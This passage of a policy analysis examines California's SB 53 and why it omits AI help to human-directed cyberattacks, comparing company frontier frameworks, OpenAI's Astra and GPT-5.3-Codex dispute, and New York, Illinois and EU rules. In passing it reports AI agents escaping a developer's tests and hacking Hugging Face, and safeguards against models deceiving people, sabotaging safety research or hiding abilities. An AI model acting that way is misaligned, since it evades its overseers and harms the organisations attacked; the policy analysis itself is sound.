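BSA argued that developers could not comply with the July draft because its definitions "do not create a measurable threshold". It also thought the test of whether a model "materially contributes" to a harm might be impossible to apply. Bommasani and colleagues partly agreed, writing that no common standards existed for measuring how much AI adds to human abilities and that methods of testing models were still immature.

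One argument is that a developer can only manage a risk it can measure. It can measure whether an agent attacks successfully on its own by running the agent on a test network and counting the successes. To measure how much a model helps human attackers, it has to recruit people with different levels of skill, give the model to some of them and compare the results. RAND ran such a trial, and within months newer agents had overtaken the models it tested.

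This is a real difference between autonomous attacks and AI help to human attackers, but not between cyberattacks and weapons. Help with a biological weapon is harder to measure than help with a cyberattack, because researchers cannot let volunteers finish building the weapon. Developers must use substitutes, such as written questions about virology or laboratory exercises with harmless materials. SB 53 still covers help with biological weapons, and it lets each large developer define its own thresholds. Google's example shows that a company can write a threshold for cyberattacks.

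The enacted clause is not easy to measure either. A test on a simulated network can show what an agent does alone, but a developer still has to decide how much human involvement counts as "meaningful". BSA's complaint about "materially contribute" applies to weapons, unsupervised attacks and loss of control, and lawmakers kept those words for all three.

A supporter of the distinction could reply that setting a threshold slightly too low would do more harm for cyberattacks than for weapons. Far more people use models to write and test software than to work with dangerous pathogens, so the mistake would affect a great deal of ordinary programming. This is a reason to set the threshold carefully, and it is a stronger reason if developers restrict models that cross the threshold than if they only publish the result.

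### Protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech from government restriction, might protect some of what a model writes. The trade groups do not appear to have raised this in their letters on SB 53 as a reason for dropping assistance, so the argument that follows is reasoned from the text and earlier court cases.

One argument is based on free speech law. Its premises are that instructions and computer code are a form of speech, and that a law aimed at their content has to pass a strict test in court while a law aimed at an agent's actions does not. If these premises hold, a clause about what a model does was less likely to be struck down than one about what it tells people.

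It is unsettled whether a model's output is speech and, if so, whose speech it is. Even instructions written by people are not always protected as speech. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. An AI developer normally has no such intention, so the decision would not automatically apply to one.

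The more serious difficulty is that SB 53 requires developers to publish information rather than restricting what a model can say, which raises a different constitutional question. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a state requirement for social media companies to report how they handled hate speech, disinformation and similar material probably violated the First Amendment. An AI company could similarly challenge SB 53, claiming that the state is forcing it to express a view on a disputed subject.

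However, such a challenge would apply to a company's assessment of weapons or unsupervised agents as much as to its assessment of help for hackers. Free speech was a better reason for caution about SB 1047, because that bill would have banned the release of some models partly because they might give people "precise instructions". It is a weak reason for a disclosure law to treat help for hackers differently.

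### Who is in charge of the costliest attacks

Another argument for counting help to human attackers is about motive, and nobody on record seems to have made this one in full either. The people most able to cause enormous losses want something specific, such as a ransom, secrets or damage to a particular enemy. To get it, they have to control the attack, which means supervising the agent. The attacks that cause the largest losses will therefore tend to have a person in charge, and SB 53 leaves those attacks out.

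The weak claim is that control requires supervision. NotPetya's makers chose when and where to release it but then had little control over what it did, and it even reached companies in Russia. It became one of the most expensive cyberattacks in history partly because its makers had given up control. An attacker that reckless might well leave an AI agent unattended.

The failure of that premise supports SB 53 less than it seems to. People still planned and launched NotPetya, so SB 53 would not have counted the attack even if a model had written the program. To justify counting assistance, it is enough that people start most of the costliest attacks, even if they do not supervise them until the end.

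Defenders of the clause can answer that it will cover more attacks by reckless people as agents become reliable enough to run alone. That is probably true, but the clause would still leave out competent gangs that supervise their agents closely, and no one in the debate gave a reason for covering the reckless attackers but not these gangs.

### Whether the loss threshold screens out routine help

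BSA and the CalChamber coalition feared that a clause on assistance would cover trivial help. Supporters can reply that the rest of the definition rules this out through the loss threshold, the material contribution test and the exclusion for public information. In July 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly wrote that the high threshold meant the bill captured "only the most dire situations". The coalition itself accepted that dangerous capabilities mattered only where they created a catastrophic risk.

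These tests work well after an attack, when investigators know the losses and can examine what the model did, but most of SB 53's duties apply beforehand. A developer whose model has millions of users cannot know which conversation, if any, will contribute to a billion-dollar loss. It might decide that someone will eventually misuse such a capable model. If every developer concluded this about every new model, the definition would no longer distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones.

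The objection is serious, but a developer does not have to predict individual conversations. It can list the few forms of help that could plausibly lead to a loss of $1 billion and test for them, for example by checking whether its model can write a self-spreading program that gets past current defences or find unknown flaws in software that most hospitals use. Limiting the rule to "expert-level" help, as the weapons clause does, would remove much of the remaining difficulty. The same problem also affects rules on autonomous attacks, because among millions of users somebody is likely to leave an agent unattended with a criminal goal.

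BSA also predicted that vague definitions would lead companies to send the state too many incident reports. This is unlikely for assistance with cyberattacks under the structure lawmakers eventually chose, because developers would have to report only harm from a catastrophic risk that had materialised, and attacks that cause a billion dollars of damage are rare.

The screening argument became stronger in September, when lawmakers dropped the duties that had applied to a dangerous capability however small the likely damage. After that, any duty concerning help to hackers would have depended on the loss threshold and the material contribution test. But the same set of amendments also removed help to hackers from the bill.

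### What a broad definition would cost

The last argument for counting assistance is that it would add little work for companies. SB 53 mostly requires them to explain what they do, and large developers already study how their models might help hackers. Secure AI Project described the duties as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". In its letter of support, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in September, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. Under a broader definition, such a company would have to add a topic to an existing document.

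Opponents disputed that disclosure would cost companies little. The CalChamber coalition objected in September that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine, and each new disclosure topic would add opportunities for error. The law ties the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation, and it protects statements about catastrophic risk that a company made reasonably and in good faith. These provisions reduce an honest company's risk of being fined but do not eliminate it.

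The coalition's concern about security is more specific to cyberattacks. In July it compared publishing a detailed account of a developer's defences to a bank publishing the positions of its cameras. BSA also warned that published safety plans could become a "roadmap for bad actors". Neither was discussing reports on how well a model helps hackers, but such reports could carry a similar danger by showing attackers which model finds flaws most easily and which requests get past its safeguards.

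SB 53 already addresses this danger by letting developers redact published documents to protect cybersecurity or public safety, and the enacted law requires summaries of risk assessments instead of full results. The same danger arises with weapons, since a terrorist could learn from a detailed report which model to use, and lawmakers evidently thought redaction was enough there.

A more awkward reply is that a law that requires so little may also achieve little. ARI pointed out that nothing in SB 53 stops a large company from announcing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks. It also quoted Newsom's own verdict that the law "does a little, not enough". If companies can satisfy the law with vague descriptions, extending it to cover AI help to human attackers would produce more vague descriptions.

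Still, even modest evidence is useful where little exists, and on this point the working group's reasoning most clearly supports the broader definition. Bommasani and colleagues gave the inconclusive evidence about hacking as their reason to explore policies that produce evidence, rather than as a reason to wait. These policies include public reporting, access for outside researchers and reports of harmful incidents. A law meant to produce evidence is most useful when it covers the least understood risks. SB 53 covers AI help with weapons but not with cyberattacks, although the working group had described the evidence on both in the same words.

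Companies may publish the missing information anyway, as Google and Anthropic have done. But Anthropic, defending SB 53 in general, warned in its letter that without the bill, competition could push developers to cut back their safety work and publish less about it. The same pressure applies to AI help to human attackers, because assessing that help for the law's purposes remains voluntary.

The claim that a broad definition imposes little burden holds only if the law's requirements stay light. Lawmakers elsewhere have borrowed from SB 53, and ARI wants a federal law with minimum standards, independent checks and emergency powers. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, already objects that SB 53 regulates how companies develop the technology, as Lima-Strong reported, and hopes for a different kind of federal standard. If a later law used the same definition to decide which models a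 company could release, a clause on assistance would burden developers and security staff far more than adding a paragraph to a report. The concerns about defenders, measurement and speech would then be much stronger than they are under SB 53.

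## Where help to human attackers is still covered

SB 53 does not count help to human attackers as a catastrophic risk, but the companies it regulates often do in their own rules. Each large developer chooses the capability thresholds in its frontier AI framework, and several have set hacking thresholds based on how much a model helps a person. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also covers such help. A company may therefore have made promises about help to hackers that SB 53 does not require, and it is unclear whether California can enforce them.

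### The companies' own thresholds

A capability threshold describes an ability that a model might develop. If the model does develop it, the company has to add safeguards or reconsider a release. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, Google in its Frontier Safety Framework, Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy and Meta in its Frontier AI Framework. All four documents are older than SB 53, and the companies revise them, so the table gives the date of each edition.

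| Threshold | What the model can do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target | Both |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, or carry out a new kind of attack from a broad goal | Unsupervised ability |
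| Google, cyber autonomy (February 2025) | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security | Unsupervised ability |
| Google, cyber uplift (February 2025) | Help significantly with high-impact attacks and cut their cost by a factor of ten or more | Help to people |
| Google, cyber uplift (September 2025) | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Help to people |
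| Anthropic, cyber operations (May 2025) | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Both |
| Meta (February 2025) | Enable an outcome such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company | Both |

These thresholds describe a model's abilities, while SB 53's clause on cyberattacks depends on what people do during an attack. A model at OpenAI's Critical level needs no human help, but if a gang chose to supervise it anyway, the attack would fall outside the law's definition. The High level is closer to a measure of help to attackers, because a model that removes a bottleneck, often a shortage of skilled people, lets the same gang attack more victims.

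Google used to have separate thresholds for autonomous attacks and for help to human attackers, known as uplift. California's committee staff quoted the uplift threshold in July 2025, when SB 53 still covered help with a cyberattack. In September, Google replaced both thresholds with a single one on uplift. Lawmakers did the opposite that month, removing help with cyberattacks from the bill and keeping autonomous attacks. Google also replaced the old test of a tenfold reduction in attackers' costs with an estimate of severe harm. A cost reduction is hard to measure, but outsiders could dispute Google's figure, whereas the estimate of severe harm is almost entirely Google's to make.

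In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to test its models' ability to carry out cyber operations and to consult experts. The policy did not require a fixed set of safeguards for models that had this ability, but it did for models that reached the weapons threshold. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. The framework lists cyber offence as a risk alongside CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic said its older policy would remain voluntary.

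A company can also set its thresholds at a much larger disaster than the law does. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that caused $50 billion in damage would be fifty times SB 53's threshold but below OpenAI's. A model that OpenAI rates below High could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law.

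### How OpenAI applied its Critical level

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Six months later, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing it to selected customers two days later.

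The Critical level concerns what a model can do without people, but OpenAI's response also covered who could use the model. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. This limit keeps those abilities away from criminals, whether they would supervise the model or leave it running, but it does little to stop an agent from escaping its developer's own tests, as happened before the breach of Hugging Face. The controls on internal work address the danger from the agents themselves. A threshold written in terms of autonomy therefore also led to safeguards against AI help to human attackers.

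If OpenAI had released Astra without the safeguards its framework requires at Critical, California's Attorney General would have had a fairly simple case. A model that can attack hardened systems without human intervention could plainly carry out an unsupervised cyberattack, which is on SB 53's list. The case is harder when a company's threshold covers only help to people. Companies have a reason to read their own thresholds narrowly, because safeguards can be expensive and slow their work. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

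### Whether California can enforce a promise about hackers

Suppose a developer's framework promises that any model that cuts attackers' costs tenfold will go only to vetted customers. The developer finds that its new model does this and sells it to everyone anyway. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and one that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million. But the law defines a framework as "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which do not include human-directed cyberattacks, so the penalty may not apply to this promise.

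On a risk-only reading, the law binds the developer only to the parts of its document that deal with catastrophic risks, so the promise about vetted customers is voluntary. The definition supports this reading directly. The bill's history supports it too, because lawmakers removed help with cyberattacks from the bill and probably did not expect the penalty clause to cover it. This reading also gives companies less reason to limit their promises, because a company's lawyers would advise it to promise less if every additional promise could bring a fine.

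On a whole-document reading, the framework is everything the company publishes under that name. The Legislature required the document to describe ten subjects, some of which, such as internal governance and the use of industry best practices, are broader than any one risk. The company may also set "multiple-tiered thresholds", which suggests that lawmakers expected some tiers to describe abilities that are worrying but not yet catastrophic. In the report that accompanies a new model, a large developer must summarise "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework, in addition to its assessments of catastrophic risk. The Legislature also directed that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and identified AI-enabled hacking as a concern in its findings.

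None of these arguments quite overcomes the definition. Governance rules and lower tiers can help manage catastrophic risks, so their presence in the list does not show that a framework may also contain binding rules about something else. A direction to construe a law liberally helps a court choose between two possible meanings, but it does not let the court ignore a definition. The risk-only reading is therefore probably right for a promise that concerns only AI help to human attackers.

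Few promises are that narrow, however. Vetting customers keeps a model away from both gangs that would supervise it and criminals who would give it a target and leave. The Attorney General could argue that the vetting rule manages the risk of unsupervised attacks, so breaking it violates SB 53 regardless of what most customers do with the model. This argument works for nearly any safeguard that limits access. It is weaker for a safeguard that affects only closely supervised use, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from correcting a hacker's code but does not apply to agents.

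Developers can also reduce the uncertainty by how they organise their documents. If a company puts its commitments on weapons and autonomous attacks in a document for SB 53, and its commitments on help to hackers in a separate voluntary policy, the state has little to enforce on the latter, even under the whole-document reading. Anthropic has separate documents, though its compliance framework lists cyber offence.

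The choice of reading affects whistleblower protection as well as the fine. If the broken promise about hackers is a violation, SB 53 protects an employee who reports it, even if the employee cannot show any danger from a catastrophic risk. The scope of the ban on misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework also depends on what the framework includes. Under the risk-only reading, a false claim that the company had vetted every customer might fall outside that ban, but California's general laws on unfair competition and false advertising could still apply.

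A company can easily withdraw even a binding commitment. ARI points out that it can "swiftly do so simply by publishing an updated policy". Because SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a change and its justification, a company could raise its threshold for help to hackers shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one. Critics and customers could judge the published justification, but the Attorney General could not reject it for being weak.

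Violations would also be hard to prove. ARI notes that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. Because companies test internally how much a model helps human hackers, outsiders may never learn that a model crossed the threshold.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over a cyber threshold arose within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that a model at the High level for cybersecurity needed special safeguards to prevent the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did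 not appear to have these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its view, the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that its wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. Based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, it believed the model lacked long-range autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

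Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The group added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

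The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including its AI safety laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding seems to have followed. The Midas Project cannot sue for the penalty. Nolan wrote that fines could run into millions of dollars, which would require several violations because each is capped at $1 million.

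The dispute leaves open whether a promise about help to hackers is binding. Hacking ability triggered the alleged duty, but the duty was to guard against a model that deceives its developer or resists control, a danger SB 53 plainly covers. OpenAI would have gained little by arguing that the promise fell outside the law, and instead said that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

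In both OpenAI's reading of its framework and SB 53's clause on cyberattacks, hacking ability matters only in combination with independence from people. That condition makes sense for safeguards against a rogue agent but would make little sense for safeguards against human attackers, since a gang can do great damage with a model that stops for new instructions every few minutes.

The dispute also shows that outsiders will find it hard to prove a breach if a company can interpret an ambiguous threshold itself, in a report that it issues with the model. The statute limits this in two ways. First, its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on misleading statements but not to the duty to comply with a framework, so an honest misreading is not automatically an excuse, although it might reduce the penalty. Second, an interpretation that changes what the framework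 requires may be a "material modification", which the company must publish in the framework itself, with reasons.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, when California's SB 53 still covered help with a cyberattack. The New York bill was stricter in most ways. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", required incident reports within 72 hours, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

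On hacking, though, the New York bill was narrower than California's July text. It had no specific clause on cyberattacks. Apart from CBRN weapons, it covered only conduct that a model carried out without meaningful human intervention and that would be a crime if a human had committed it. The listed crimes included soliciting a crime and aiding and abetting one, so a model's help to a criminal could count, but only if the model gave it without meaningful human intervention. An agent that stole passwords and offered them to a gang on its own initiative might have qualified, but a chatbot that answered the gang's questions probably would not have, because the gang was directing it.

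Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is much closer to SB 53. It dropped the ban on release and appears to have adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes expert-level help with weapons but counts a cyberattack only if it lacks meaningful human oversight. New York's law therefore has the same gap as California's, and a company could satisfy both definitions without telling either state how useful its model is to human hackers.

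Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). These audits could help with the problem of proof, because someone outside the company would see whether a model had crossed a threshold and what the company did next. An audit of the company's whole framework would cover a threshold for AI help to human attackers, but an audit of only the risks that the law defines could leave that threshold out, much as California's Attorney General might have to.

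California considered audits too. The amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in July 2025 would have required developers to hire an auditor every year from 2030 to check that they were following their own protocols. Lawmakers dropped the requirement in September, in the same amendments that removed help with cyberattacks from the bill.

The European Union's rules are the clearest example of a broader approach. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Developers that have not signed must still comply with the act, which allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever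 is higher.

The code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, harmful manipulation and cyber offence. Cyber offence means the risk that a model will enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The code specifically includes cases where a model makes it much easier for malicious people to start attacking, or greatly increases the damage they can do. It sets no condition on human oversight, so it covers attackers who approve every step as well as those who leave an agent running on its own.

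This wording covers help to both novices and experts. A model lowers the barrier to entry if it lets a beginner attack a company, and it increases the damage if it helps a state's hackers attack a hundred companies at once. The code also lists the tasks through which a model might add to the damage, such as finding flaws, writing programs that exploit them and running many attacks at once.

European law also requires more of a company once it has found a risk. A signatory has to define tiers of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and hold back any model whose risks are unacceptable. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if its model contributed to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53 sets no such limit on release and allows more time for most reports.

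However, Californians may see little of what companies tell Europe. In a press release about SB 53, the California State Senate contrasted the two systems, noting that under EU law companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency. A developer that signed the code has to study how its model helps hackers and show European officials the results, but it doesn't have to publish all of them. For companies that sell in both places, a broader definition in California would mostly require them to publish a summary of work they already have to do.

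SB 53 contains a small link to the EU's rules. It requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". If the EU's treatment of cyber offence becomes an international standard or normal industry practice, each large developer would have to explain in its California framework how it deals with that standard. A developer could say that it does not follow the standard, so the requirement would make the omission visible but not prevent it.

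### Changing the definition

Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom, told Mission Local in 2026 that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's formal update process, a yearly Department of Technology review first due by January 1, 2027, covers who has to comply, not which harms count. The department must consider matters such as federal and international thresholds, simplicity, and whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers.

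The department must also "assess recent evidence and developments relevant to the purposes of this chapter". It may describe how AI has helped hackers in that assessment, but the statute does not require it to recommend anything about them. Its recommendations have no effect until the Legislature acts on them. The rulemaking power that lawmakers dropped from the bill would not have covered the list of harms either.

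ARI suggested that a future federal law give an agency wider power to adjust which incidents companies must report and what their frameworks must contain. The agency could then add AI help to human attackers to those requirements after a serious attack, or after tests showed that the help had become much more useful to them. But the agency could later remove it just as easily, and companies would be less certain what to prepare for.

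The other reports that SB 53 requires from 2027 will do little to show lawmakers the gap. The Office of Emergency Services will summarise critical safety incidents, which will rarely include human-directed cyberattacks. Members of the public may report such an attack to the office, but it does not have to review their reports. The official press release on SB 53 could also mislead legislators about whether there is a gap, because it lists "major cyber-attacks" among the incidents companies must report without mentioning the condition on human oversight.

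Most proposals for change in 2026 concerned agents that acted without permission. OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models in training or evaluation is the most specific of these. OpenAI's wording sets no condition on human oversight, so the duty would apply even if a researcher was supervising the agent. But it concerns what a model does before release, and criminals normally use models after release.

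Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes control systems for AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could protect OpenAI from competition. Monitoring requires staff, technology and internal policies that large companies can afford more easily than new ones. In 2025 OpenAI had itself warned Newsom that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb such costs. Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary. The objection would also apply to a duty to assess AI help to human attackers, but less strongly if lawmakers limited the duty to large frontier developers, as they did with frameworks.

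OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. That law, too, would address autonomous attacks, and it would cover attacks directed by a person only if lawmakers defined an agent's hack to include them.

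*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports Senator Wiener's view that Governor Newsom should have chosen the original bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Returning to that bill would bring back its clause on precise instructions, though Wiener was talking about the breach by OpenAI's agents.

On September 4, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, the Illinois representative who wrote Senate Bill 315, jointly urged AI companies to agree on a common pace of development that outside experts could verify. They said such an agreement should not replace legislation. Their statement, as KTVU reports it, was about models "going rogue", not about criminals who use them.

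Later that month *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors*, in the commentary newsletter AI Central, reported that OpenAI had dropped its opposition to four California bills and that Newsom had signed two of them. It described the result as the first state framework for independent AI auditing. KTVU had credited Illinois with the first audit requirement, but both can be right if California regulates auditors without requiring every developer to hire one. No California bill from 2026 seems to have proposed restoring help with cyberattacks to SB 53's definition.

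AI Central reported that US senators were negotiating a bill that would give frontier AI developers a duty of care. Developers would have to design products to minimise catastrophic risks and submit to federal assessments. Whether the duty would cover help to hackers depends on how the senators define those risks. The senators might be more receptive to covering such help than California's lawmakers were, because the bill's sponsors cited Anthropic's disclosure that its models had assisted people in weapons research.

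OpenAI also wants a national law. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, proposed mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, and expected a chance to pass a law in early 2027, when a new Congress arrives. He described "ongoing, persistent" attacks from AI systems as the danger to prepare for, and expected the threat to come from freely available models, many of them Chinese. People will deliberately use many of those models against targets, so a law that covered only unsupervised attacks would leave out part of the threat he described.

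Federal law could change California's position without an amendment to SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's and is meant to deal with catastrophic risk. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rule instead of California's, but breaking that rule violates SB 53. If the federal rule required reports of large attacks that people carried out with AI, California could penalise a developer for failing to report one. This would apply only to incident reports, and only to developers that chose the federal rule.

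Congress could also override SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own. A national law with a broad definition would make California's narrower wording matter less, but one that copied SB 53's definition and barred states from going further would make the exclusion of human-directed cyberattacks much harder to undo, because California could no longer do so by amending its own statute.
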